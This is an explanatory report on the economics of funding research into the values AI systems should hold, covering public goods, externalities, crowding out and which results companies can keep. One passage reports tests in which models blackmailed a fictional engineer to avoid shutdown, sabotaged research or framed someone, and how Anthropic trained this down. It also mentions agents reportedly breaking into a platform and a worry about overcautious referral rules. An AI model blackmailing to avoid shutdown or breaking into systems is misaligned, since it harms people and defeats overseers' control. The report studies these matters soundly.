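# Who Pays for Research on the Values AI Should Hold: Companies, Philanthropy and Government

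## What values research is and who benefits from it

Values research helps people decide which values, priorities and limits an artificial intelligence (AI) system should have. It includes philosophy, social science, public consultation and experiments on how AI models behave. Companies that train models use the results, but so can anyone else, because much of the work is published. Economists call something a public good when one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. They expect markets to supply too little of such goods. How far this applies to values research depends on who benefits from the work and who has a reason to pay for it.

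A tenant might ask an AI assistant how to phrase a complaint to the landlord about a neighbour. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how assistants trust their users, lists this request among situations where the consequences fall on a particular third party and the assistant has only the user's word for what happened. The complaint may be fair, or it may leave out the tenant's own part in the quarrel, and the neighbour could lose a home over it. Somebody could study whether the assistant should write the strongest letter it can or first ask what the neighbour would say, but it is hard to see who would pay them. The tenant came for a letter and may find questions on the neighbour's behalf a nuisance. The company behind the assistant wants the tenant to come back. The neighbour has the most to lose from a bad answer but is not part of any transaction in which they could pay for a better one.

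Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) is a small example of this work. The note, from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, took its author a couple of days. The author imagined people asking for advice, wrote down the answers an AI ought to give, and compared them with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one scenario, an aide to a US senator asks which health bills to prioritise, given that the senator wants bills that will pass and be popular with constituents. The author wanted the assistant to answer the question, then openly and separately raise a pandemic preparedness bill that did badly on both counts but might matter enormously to everyone else. A couple of the systems mentioned the bill's impact, but only in passing. From such cases the author drafted a rule that the assistant should be more willing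 to raise a harm or benefit the user has overlooked when the stakes are higher and the user is more receptive. The conclusions rest on one person's judgement of a handful of answers, and the author calls them very tentative. Like most work in the field, the project produced a page or so of reasoned text that any AI company could adopt.

### Deciding on values and building them in

Value specification means deciding and writing down which values, priorities and limits an AI system should have. Making the system follow them is a separate job, and an engineering one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which states how the ChatGPT maker's models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for help in harming another person. The aim of being as helpful as possible then conflicts with the aim of minimising harm. Better engineering will make a model follow its makers' answer more closely, but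 the makers still have to choose that answer.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mostly rejects the idea that more intelligent models will work out for themselves how they should behave. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective test, but it does not settle which trade-offs to make in ethics, where people disagree about the right result. OpenAI therefore describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it sets out the behaviour the company wants and leaves open how training will produce it.

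In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence separates the normative problem of choosing a target from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. He adds that the target shifts over time, partly because AI systems may change the preferences people later use to judge them. Philosophy mainly helps with choosing the target, while surveys and experiments mainly help establish the facts that the choice depends on. The open questions in Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* include whether a model should blow the whistle to help prevent an extreme concentration of power, and whether it should be so strict about honesty that it tells children the truth about Santa.

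Specification and engineering overlap somewhat. In *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) discuss the seemingly harmless rule of always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional. They worry that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person might learn more generally to put protecting itself above meeting people's needs. Whoever chooses the rule therefore needs to know how training on it affects the model's other behaviour. Experiments that test this count as values research because they inform the choice of rule, whereas work that makes training cheaper without affecting that choice does not.

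### Aligned with whom

AI researchers use "alignment" for the task of giving AI systems the goals people want them to have, often without specifying which people. In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit draw a distinction that matters a good deal for funding. They call it direct alignment when a system pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others, and social alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects.

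In their first example, a developer named Ted builds a program to screen résumés. He wants it to be free of racial bias, so he removes race from the training data. The program still infers race from names, addresses and colleges, and its decisions are biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program doesn't do what Ted wanted. In the second example, Mark builds a recommender that maximises the time people spend engaging with a social network. He learns that it sharply increases political polarisation but carries on. The recommender does exactly what Mark wanted, but its effect on society makes this a failure of social alignment.

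Korinek and Balwit also give a variant in which Mark is dismayed to learn about the polarisation. The recommender and its effect on the public are the same, but this is now a failure of direct alignment, since Mark set too narrow a goal for his own purposes. Ted will pay for a remedy, and the dismayed Mark may too. If Mark doesn't care about the polarisation, he has no reason to pay, although the damage is just as large.

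Economists call that damage an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and that the price leaves out. For example, guests at a late party enjoy the music while the neighbours lose sleep. Social alignment requires a balance of benefits and costs that society would choose, even if some externalities remain. A firm whose AI helps it win customers from a competitor harms the competitor, but most societies accept this as long as the firm obeys the law and consumers benefit.

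That assumes society has a collective choice, and often it does not. Suppose three people rank three policies for the tenant's letter: write it as asked (A), ask for the neighbour's side first (B), or decline (C). The first person ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. By two votes to one, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle. Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and in 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule for combining individual rankings that meets a few modest conditions will sometimes produce such a cycle, unless one person dictates the result.

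Korinek and Balwit conclude that social preferences give only a partial ordering. People may agree that A is better than both B and C but have no common view on whether B is better than C. On their account, a system is socially aligned if its choices never contradict the comparisons people generally agree on, such as that saving lives is desirable. The larger the group, the fewer such comparisons it will share. Where people have no common view, a survey can't uncover society's answer, because there is none yet. Values research can still work out whom each option would affect and how, and it may find an option that more people can accept.

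### Whose interests a sale leaves out

Customers pay for an AI service according to what it is worth to them. Effects on non-users, the people a system affects who neither buy nor use it, count in the sale only as far as the buyer or seller cares about them. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built around a single user, distinguishes several ways such people become involved. An assistant may handle information about them, sense them in a shared space, or expose them to its outputs and actions. The tenant's neighbour and the applicants whom Ted's program turns down are all non-users.

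In some cases almost everyone would agree on what an assistant owes people other than the user. For example, *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (2025) argues that an assistant should push back when a user tells it about a plan to make a fake pornographic image of someone. The complaint to the landlord is harder, because complaining is legitimate. Askell and colleagues compare their model to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not violate the safety codes that protect other people. The comparison is good but limited, because a contractor can look up the code, and nobody has written one for most of what an assistant does. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents and found that neither gave detail on what an assistant should do unprompted for people other than the user, or how to weigh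 this against helpfulness.

Future people, unlike the neighbour, cannot complain to the company. Their stake depends on whether today's choices last, and MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that some may. They define character as a system's stable dispositions in ethically significant situations, such as how honest or obedient it is. The public does not yet have firm expectations of how AI should behave, and the first systems people use will shape those expectations. Companies will build AI as a pure instrument if people get used to that, whereas people who get used to AI with ethical commitments will be shocked if it helps with unethical plans. Each generation of models also helps to develop the next.

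MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the opposite view, that competition between companies and the instructions of users will undo most of what anyone decides today. They answer that these pressures narrow the range of characters an AI could have but still leave more than one possible. Neither side can measure much to support its view. If the sceptics are right, present research into AI values will matter little to people not yet born, and the case for funding it on their behalf is weaker.

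Sales also fail to reflect harm to society as a whole, which builds up from many uses that are each acceptable. Großmann points to institutions that rely on the effort it takes to write to them. Anyone could always submit hundreds of comments or filings to a public body, but few people had the time. AI makes it quick, and enough people doing it can overwhelm offices that expect only as much as people can write themselves. *Position* (2026), a paper which argues that developers should align AI with people's aspirations and not with their flaws, makes a similar point about flattery. A hypothetical bias of 1 per cent towards telling users what they want to hear would be hard to notice in any one conversation, but over a billion conversations it would amount to ten million slanted answers. Users are among those harmed here, but each bears only a small part of the harm that their own use adds,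 so even a self-interested customer who understood the whole problem would have little reason to pay extra for an assistant that avoided it.

### Two different reasons for underfunding

A public good is one that is neither rival nor excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, which is true of a sandwich but not of a weather forecast. It is excludable if its owner can keep out people who do not pay, as a cinema can. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues set out the combinations in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Fish in the open ocean are rival, but it is hard to stop people from catching them. Academic journals are non-rival but can require a subscription. A stable climate is a public good because it is both non-rival and non-excludable.

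Non-excludable goods invite free riding, which means benefiting from a good while others pay for it. If the households on a dark lane collect money for a street lamp, one that refuses to contribute still gets the light, but if enough of them refuse, the lamp won't be installed. Blomquist and colleagues apply this argument to AI safety in general: a company bears the cost of its safety work but can't capture the full benefit, so markets may provide too little. The argument seems to apply well to values research too. Once someone has published a good rule for the tenant's letter, every AI company can use it without leaving less for the others. But a company can keep its findings secret, so how public the good is depends partly on whether the funder publishes.

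The fact that AI products have external effects does not imply that knowledge about the right values is a public good, or vice versa. Suppose a social network finds a way to reduce the polarisation that its recommender causes, but the method works only with the network's own data. The product has a large externality, yet nobody else can use the knowledge. Or suppose a university publishes a study of how much detail patients like in a medical answer. The result is a public good because every AI company can copy it, but the people who gain are mostly the companies' own users.

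The two problems also have different remedies. Korinek and Balwit discuss taxes as a classic answer to externalities, and a tax on polarising recommendations would give Mark a reason to care about polarisation. But he might still wait for a competitor to pay for the research and then copy it. A grant would get the research done, but Mark could ignore it. Work on how assistants should treat people like the tenant's neighbour probably suffers from both problems, because the beneficiaries are not customers and competitors can use the results without paying for them.

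This report asks how much values research goes undone for these reasons, which parts of it companies have reason to fund, and what philanthropy, governments and specially designed funding schemes can add. Customers may already pay indirectly for part of the field. OpenAI reports that dozens of people have contributed text to its Model Spec, so at least one company with paying customers puts staff time into value specification. MacAskill and Davidson observe that the public cares intensely about some AI behaviour, such as producing child sexual abuse material, and hardly at all about what AIs say on the foundations of ethics. They expect market pressure to be weak in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis, and wherever users do not much mind what the system does. If so, any shortfall lies in particular areas of values research.

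A lack of customers also would not prove that the research is underfunded, since donors or governments may already pay for it, and some research is not worth its cost. It would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if companies spent heavily on questions about neighbours, overloaded public offices and people not yet born when no sale or lawsuit depended on the answer.

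## How a funding shortfall arises

Calling research underfunded requires some idea of how much funding would be enough. Economists usually take theirs from Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of public goods. His two-and-a-half-page paper drew strong criticism, but *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009) recounts how a whole field grew out of it.

A sandwich is worth making if the person who eats it values it at more than it costs. A public good benefits many people at once, so its cost should be compared with its total value to all of them. Suppose another $1,000 of research on letters like the tenant's would benefit 10,000 people by 20 cents each. The total benefit is $2,000, so the research is worth doing, even though no one in the group would pay even a dollar for it.

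More generally, let G be total spending on the research and Bᵢ(G) the benefit to person i, in dollars. Society's net gain is the sum of everyone's benefits minus G. If each extra dollar does a little less good than the one before, the net gain is greatest where

B₁′(G) + B₂′(G) + … + Bₙ′(G) = 1.

This equation is the Samuelson condition. Each term on the left is one person's marginal benefit, or what that person gains from one more dollar of spending. The right-hand side is the marginal cost, which is 1 because another dollar of research costs a dollar. Society gains by spending more until the sum falls to 1, after which the money would do more good elsewhere.

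*Allocation and Distribution* (Bergstrom, 2002) credits Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen with earlier versions of the rule, and Samuelson with making clear that what people would give up for a public good usually depends on how much they have. In Bergstrom's example, Claude and Dorothy share a fixed amount of wealth, and Claude cares more about the public good than Dorothy does. His equations imply that they should spend about half their wealth on it if Dorothy gets nearly everything that remains, but about two-thirds if Claude does. This matters for values research because many of the people with most at stake have little money, and people not yet born have none. Somebody has to decide how much their benefits count before the rule can determine how much to spend.

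A funder acting alone compares the extra dollar only with the part of the benefit that it receives or cares about. If that part is a fixed share s of the total, the funder stops where s times the sum of marginal benefits equals 1. A firm with a share of 5 per cent therefore stops when the next dollar would still produce $20 of benefit for society. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, derive the same rule for benchmarks, which are tests of what AI systems can do. A producer who captures only a fraction of a good benchmark's value invests less in it than would be best for society. This result follows from their assumptions, and they do not estimate the fraction.

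### Why firms underfund basic research

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) begins with risk as a reason firms invest too little in research. Nobody can fully predict what research will find, so firms that dislike risk will avoid some projects worth doing. Insurance would help in principle, but a firm insured against failure has less reason to succeed, just as a householder with fire insurance may take less care to prevent fires. A large corporation can partly solve the problem by spreading its risk over many small projects.

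Arrow then argues that information is hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge what a finding is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Patents give only partial protection. If someone discovers that a metal resists heat, a patent might make users of that metal pay, but it will hardly apply to a second inventor who takes the hint and tests related metals. Staff also take what they know to their next employer.

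Even perfect protection would limit the use of findings. Because a finding is non-rival, society gains most if everyone can use it for what it costs to pass on, but at that price the discoverer earns nothing. A higher price rewards the discoverer but excludes some people who could have used the finding. Arrow concludes that a market economy will invest too little in research and, to the extent that firms profit from their findings, will also use those findings too little.

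He expects the shortfall to be worst in basic research, which is used mainly as an input to other research. Much of values research is of this kind. A study of what people think an assistant owes to third parties could inform rules for the tenant's letter and for advice to a senator's aide, as well as studies that nobody has planned yet. The team that ran it would struggle to trace those uses, let alone charge for them.

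Richard Nelson had made a similar case in 1959. *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006) reaffirms his central claim that basic research makes later inventions possible, often in areas nobody could predict, and that its results should therefore be public. His early paper also explained that universities and public laboratories usually suit basic research better than business laboratories because they have stronger reasons to publish. But he no longer thinks basic researchers mostly ignore practical uses, since researchers in fields such as oncology and computer science pursue deep understanding with practical problems in mind. He also objects to treating universities merely as a response to market failure, because they have traditions and purposes of their own.

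Second, what companies would pay for by themselves is a poor basis for estimating underfunding, because philosophers and social scientists would study values even if no company did. Arrow observed that universities, governments and private individuals had always paid for most basic research. He thought that enough research would happen only with funding from government or another nonprofit body, but he found it hard to say how much they should spend. At most, he hoped to estimate the returns on past research and adjust spending accordingly.

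### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose spending G million dollars on a body of values research brings society a benefit worth 20√G million dollars. The first $1 million brings a benefit of $20 million, and quadrupling the spending only doubles the benefit. An additional dollar of spending brings about 10/√G dollars of benefit, which falls to one dollar when G is 100, so the best level of spending is $100 million.

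Suppose an AI firm captures 5 per cent of the benefit, though in practice its share would depend on things like secrecy and competition. It spends until 0.05 × 10/√G equals 1, at G = 0.25. For any share s, the firm spends 100s². Because the share is squared, a firm that captures half as much of the benefit funds only a quarter as much research. Bergstrom's lecture gives a small example of the same rule, in which two people benefit equally from a public good. The best amount is 1, but either person choosing alone stops at ¼.

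If four such firms act separately, they fund 0.25 in total, the same as one firm would alone. Once any of them have put in that amount, another dollar would return less than a dollar to any one firm. If they act together, their combined share is 20 per cent and they fund 4. Their joint profit from the research rises from 1.75 to 4, so they have good reason to make a deal.

Each of the four firms has an even better reason not to share the cost. If they split the cost of 4 equally, each pays 1 and receives 2, a gain of 1. If one leaves, the other three have a combined share of 15 per cent and fund 2.25. The firm that left pays nothing and still receives 1.5, so it gains 0.5 more than if it had stayed.

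A philanthropist who cares about 30 per cent of the benefit will fund 9. The firms then fund nothing, because at that level another dollar would bring each of them only about 17 cents. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. They are referring to powerful states, but this philanthropist would also qualify, despite funding far less than 100.

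| Who pays | Total spending | Benefit to society | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm with a 5% share | 0.25 | 10 | 9.75 |
| Four such firms, separately | 0.25 | 10 | 9.75 |
| The same four firms, jointly | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| A philanthropist with a 30% share | 9 | 60 | 51 |
| Best level | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The philanthropist provides only 9 per cent of the best level of spending, but this produces 51 per cent of the possible net benefit because the first projects do the most good. A large shortfall in spending can therefore cause a much smaller loss of benefit. How much smaller depends on how quickly returns diminish, which nobody has measured for values research.

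### When one funder's money replaces another's

Suppose the government now makes a grant of 2 from tax revenue to the same research. The philanthropist still wants a total of 9, so gives 7 instead of 9, and the total does not change. Economists call it crowding out when one funder's money replaces money another would have spent. The philanthropist may do good elsewhere with the 2 saved. If the government gave 12, the philanthropist would give nothing, and the total would rise by only 3.

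Bergstrom, Blume and Varian analysed this problem in a much more general model in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). Suppose $100 is moved from one donor to another who supports the same cause. If the first then gives $100 less and the second $100 more, the cause receives the same amount as before, and each donor has as much left to spend on other things as before. Neither has a reason to adjust their giving further, so the total doesn't change. The same reasoning applies to a tax that takes money from donors and spends it on the cause they were already supporting.

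The result has limits. The total can change if so much money moves that somebody starts or stops giving. A tax on people who gave nothing can also raise the total, because it leaves the donors better off, and in the general model they spend part of that gain on the cause. (The invented example leaves this out, since the philanthropist's interest in research there does not depend on wealth.) *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* finds that when people do not know one another's incomes, each dollar from the government can displace a dollar of private giving, or less, or more.

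Another objection is that the 1986 model assumes donors care only about how much the cause receives in total, so that anyone else's dollar is as good as their own. In 1990 the economist James Andreoni proposed that donors also enjoy the act of giving, which he called "warm glow". If such a philanthropist responds to the grant by cutting a gift from 9 to 7, the total stays the same, but the philanthropist loses some of that enjoyment. If giving one more dollar brings more enjoyment when the gift is smaller, the philanthropist will cut by less than 2, and the grant will raise the total. Foundations that want credit for a project, or staff who believe in it, might behave similarly.

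In 2026 a writer on an online forum similarly argued that each AI company does as much safety work as its commercial interests justify, so a donor who pays for similar work allows the company to do less. The writer thought the problem had grown since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because companies now had stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. The writer also argued that safety work that prevents visible failures may prevent the alarm that would have moved companies and governments to act. The writer therefore favoured work that companies are unlikely to do, such as ambitious technical research and political advocacy.

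The writer offered a simplified model and no measurements. The first mechanism is also limited, since a donor cannot displace more than the company would have spent. In the invented example, the philanthropist's 9 displaces 0.25 from the firms. Displacement should be a serious worry for research on making assistants reliable for paying customers, but a slight one for research on what assistants owe those customers' neighbours. The second mechanism has no such limit, but it applies mainly to failures that cause alarm, which an unfair letter to a landlord would rarely do.

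### One discoverer, many adopters

So far the example has treated research as the sum of all funders' contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, considers two other cases. With a best-shot good, the largest single contribution determines how much everyone benefits, as when several teams look for a cure and one finds it. Everyone's benefit from a weakest-link good depends only on the smallest contribution. If landowners each maintain a stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the town floods.

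Hirshleifer concludes that underprovision is less severe for weakest-link goods than for ordinary public goods, and more severe for best-shot goods. A landowner who neglects the wall cannot rely on the neighbours' stretches, whereas a team that gives up on the cure loses little if another team is likely to find it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute to such goods one after another, and the results strongly supported the predictions. Harrison and Hirshleifer also note that free riding is generally far less common than traditional theory predicts, which is a reason to treat the 0.25 in the worked example as pessimistic.

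Values research has features of both. Once one team has worked out a good rule for the tenant's letter, a second team that reaches the same rule adds little, so discovery looks like a best-shot good. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows at the start which approach will succeed. Arrow recommended running a wide variety of studies early on and dropping the less promising ones as evidence comes in. Having several teams work on the same question may be a sensible way to do this.

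The benefit of the research also depends on which companies adopt its results. If three of four companies adopt the rule for letters, they protect the people their own users complain about, which is most of the benefit. But if three companies train their assistants to refuse to help overwhelm a public office with filings and the fourth does not, anyone who wants to do it can use the fourth company's assistant, so the benefit depends on the least careful company.

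The weakest-link structure is also less able to prevent a shortfall when most of the benefit goes to outsiders. If the benefit is again 20√G, but G is now the smallest amount that any of four firms spends on adopting a rule, the best level of spending is 6.25 each. Firms that each capture a quarter of the benefit would choose that level, provided they expect the others to do the same, because no firm can free ride. Firms that each capture 5 per cent would spend only 0.25 each. They still cannot free ride on one another, but four-fifths of the benefit goes to people who are not paying. More grants for discovery would do little about this, since the missing money is for putting a known rule into practice.

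### Measured returns to ordinary research

Economists have measured the gap between what firms gain and what society gains from ordinary research and development (R&D). This is hard mainly because one firm's R&D can help other firms, which learn from it, but also hurt competitors, which lose sales to it. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects for US firms. They used patents to judge which firms worked on similar technology and sales to judge which ones competed for the same customers. To help establish whether R&D caused the effects, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter R&D budgets for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is. The gains from learning outweighed the lost sales, and the gross return to society was at least twice the return to the firm.

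*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the work with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. It estimated the return on additional R&D at 57.7 per cent for society and 13.6 per cent for the firm, a ratio of about four to one, compared with roughly three to one in the original study. The social return combines the effect of a firm's R&D on its own output with a much larger effect on the output of firms that use similar technology. The private return combines the effect on the firm's own output with the business it takes from competitors, which makes up nearly three-quarters of the private return by the paper's formula. Because that business is a transfer from rivals and not a benefit to society, the ratio of the private return to the social return, about 24 per cent, is not a value for s.

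Estimates for publicly funded research are often higher still. Clancy's *May 2025 Updates* (2025) compares an estimated social return of 140 to 210 per cent on US public R&D outside defence with an average of 67 per cent for all R&D. The lower figure comes from Jones and Summers, whose method, described in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), starts from the whole economy so that gains and losses between firms cancel out. The higher estimate comes from Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, who argue in a follow-up, *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, that it broadly agrees with earlier evidence on private and total R&D. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) gives a range of £5 to £20 in social value for each £1 invested.

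Governments miss part of the benefit too. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) examines how productivity in 69 other economies responded to changes in American research budgets between 1980 and 2019. It roughly estimates that the world gains about twice as much from US non-defence public R&D as the United States does. In the worked example, a government that counted only its own half of the benefit would fund 25, well above the philanthropist's 9 but only a quarter of the best level.

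These findings make it credible that research can benefit society far more than it benefits whoever pays for it, but they are much weaker evidence of the size of that gap for values research. Lucking and colleagues studied listed companies that hold patents, and used measures such as sales to estimate benefits. Values research produces few patents, and a better rule can save the tenant's neighbour from an unfair eviction without raising any company's output. Their headline figures also assume that all firms are alike in size and in their links to one another. The gap for values research could well be wider than four to one, since so many of the people who benefit are not customers. But a wide gap does not imply a high return. A useless study has no private or social value, and no one has calculated what past values research projects were worth, as Arrow hoped would be done for research.

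### When some people would rather not have it

The argument so far rests on the assumption that more research leaves everyone at least slightly better off, which is often false for research on values. People who think an assistant should write whatever its user asks for will not welcome research that leads companies to train assistants to raise the neighbour's side. By their own standards they are worse off, so their terms in Samuelson's sum are negative, and they can't opt out of the effects. A street lamp benefits nearly everyone, but someone whose bedroom window is beside it may prefer the dark and can't opt out either.

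The sum can include losses as well as gains. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that supporters of a rule gain 30√G from research that promotes it and opponents lose 10√G. The total is still 20√G, so the best level is still 100. But a donor who counts the supporters' gains and ignores the opponents' losses will fund 225, more than twice the best level. If the opponents lose as much as the supporters gain, the best level is zero, but the donor still funds 225. Disagreement can therefore turn a shortfall into an excess, and the donors most willing to fill a gap may be those who feel most strongly about the answer.

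Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, observes that in most public decisions no option is best for everyone. The condition then finds the level at which the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. It leaves open whether they must do so, and nobody has proposed paying people who dislike an AI company's rules. Bergstrom adds that the simple rule assumes taxes themselves do no damage. If raising a dollar in tax cost society $1.25, the best level in the original example would fall from 100 to 64.

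People who disagree about which values companies should adopt may still benefit from the same research. Both sides of the argument over the tenant's letter, for example, could use a study of how often such letters are unfair. But findings influence what companies do, so even a sound study can leave someone worse off by strengthening the case for a rule they oppose. The case for more funding is therefore strongest for research that establishes facts all sides need, or that works out how to honour values nearly everyone shares, such as not helping a user make fake pornography of a real person. It is weakest for work that argues one side of a lasting dispute. Nobody can say whether that work is underfunded or overfunded without first deciding how to measure what people lose when the AI systems around them follow values they reject.

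## Which results a company can keep for itself

In the worked example, every firm captured 5 per cent of the benefit from every piece of research. Economists call this share appropriability, and for real companies it varies widely from one result to another. It depends on whether and how soon competitors can copy a result, and whether the copy would be useful to them.

In 1986 the economist David Teece explained why one firm can profit from copying an invention when another can't. The British company EMI introduced its CT scanner, the first of its kind, to the United States in 1973. By 1979 it had lost the lead, and by 1981 it was out of the scanner business. Hospitals that bought scanners also needed training, servicing and support, and competitors such as General Electric were better at providing them. Teece called these complementary assets, meaning the things besides an invention that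 a firm needs to make money from it. If an invention is easy to copy, most of the profit goes to whoever owns these assets.

In AI, the complementary assets include computing power, a capable model, training data and a large base of users. A philosopher who works out a good rule for the tenant's letter has none of these, but the companies that have them can profit from the rule no matter who discovered it.

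The public-good label fits some outputs of values research much better than others. The lengths of the leads in this table are rough judgements.

| Output | Does one use leave less for others? | Can a company keep rivals out? | How long does a lead last? | What else does a company need to profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | No | Only by secrecy, and the product's behaviour gives much away | Until publication, or until rivals study the product | A model that can follow the conclusion |
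| Written model specifications | No | Yes while secret, no after an open release | Hardly at all after release | Training methods, data and computing power |
| Public-opinion data | No | Yes, but rivals can run their own survey | Months for a survey, longer for records of a company's own users | Staff who can turn opinions into rules |
| Training methods | No | Partly, by publishing the idea and keeping the data | Probably months | A capable model, good data and engineers |
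| Behavioural tests | Not at first, but a test wears out as developers train for it | Yes, while the questions stay secret | Until the questions leak or models outgrow them | The means to fix what the test finds, or outsiders' trust in the score |
| Staff know-how | Yes, since nobody can work everywhere at once | Yes, until people leave | As long as they stay and the work still needs them | Computing power and access to models |

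### Arguments, specifications and surveys

Copyright protects the wording of an argument, not the idea. A company could keep its reasoning secret, but it can't hide the behavior of an assistant it sells. A competitor can ask the assistant for a hundred letters to landlords and read them. Forethought's comparison of assistants on cases like the senator's aide took one person little time. A competitor would learn the assistant's rule this way but not the reasons for it, which matter in cases the rule doesn't cover.

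The two best-known specifications are free for anyone to copy, so a start-up could lawfully adopt either one or combine parts of both. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* and the constitution itself, by Askell and colleagues, both state that the constitution is released under a Creative Commons CC0 deed, which allows any use without permission. OpenAI released its February 2025 version of the Model Spec on the same terms.

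A company that copied Anthropic's constitution for Claude would get a set of considered decisions about hard cases and avoid much of the argument behind them. But its model would behave no differently until the company found a way to train on the text. Anthropic calls the constitution a crucial part of its training process and still warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

Survey data is easier to keep than an argument, because a company can publish its conclusions without the responses. But a competitor can also pay a few thousand people to say what an assistant owes a user's neighbour. A company's records of what its own users ask for give it a more durable advantage, because competitors can't see them. However, when a tenant asks for help in a quarrel with a neighbour, those records contain only the tenant's side. The public consultations that some AI companies have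 run could help supply the missing views, but once the findings are published, competitors can copy them as easily as those of any other survey.

### What a rival needs besides the text

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its own models from doing this. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in made-up situations where it could get its way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On average, it did so 22 per cent of the time.

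The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then produced new examples using an added instruction to think carefully and act openly, which they deleted before training. The assistant in these examples still resisted, but was more likely to reason about its ethics and values. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1 per cent.

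Another set of examples did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much data. In these examples, people asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant helped them think the problem through, although the assistant never faced any temptation itself. The model trained on these examples also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

Claude drafted each answer in these examples, reread it beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well before teaching it to act as an assistant. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In further tests on a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through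 a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results.

Researchers could do this only after someone at Anthropic had written down what Claude should value, and the work made the model less likely to blackmail a customer's staff. This clearly shows that stating values can improve a product. It is weaker evidence that a company profits from choosing the right values, because the researchers did not compare constitutions with different content, and almost everyone opposes blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues add that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well as the ones they wrote, which emphasised psychological health. If so, much of the commercial benefit may come from giving a model some decent and coherent character, and deciding what it owes the tenant's neighbour may add little.

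A competitor can now copy both the constitution and the outline of the method. Kutasov and colleagues caution that other companies' models may respond differently and that details they did not record may matter. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, had a similar problem reproducing work from OpenAI, which had shown that reinforcement learning aimed at traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour well beyond those traits but had not released its training data. They made their own data and reproduced the main results on a small open model with only 100 training steps. The effect was much weaker on other models. They suspect that their data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve. They also put their data and code online, which makes the method easier to copy.

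Companies seem to value even a short lead. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying the publication of "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

### Research that benefits the company and the public together

A flu jab protects the person who gets it and the people they would otherwise infect. Many people who would never pay to protect strangers still get the jab. In the 1980s, Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler developed a theory of such goods, which they called joint products because one purchase yields a private benefit to the buyer and a public benefit to everyone.

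The worked example left out the benefits a firm can keep for itself. Suppose a firm that spends $g million on research also gains $4√g million from improvements to its own product, but only from research it does itself. Acting alone, it now spends $6.25 million instead of $250,000. If a donor gives $9 million to the same field, the firm cuts its spending to about $5.3 million. Without the private gain, it would have stopped spending altogether. Joint products therefore reduce both the shortfall and the crowding out. Cornes and Sandler showed that one contributor's spending can even lead another to spend more, if the private and public benefits make each other more valuable.

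This helps the tenant's neighbour only if the same research produces both benefits. Training an assistant not to blackmail people pleases customers. It may also make the assistant fairer to people who aren't in the conversation, depending on how widely the training generalises beyond the situations in its data.

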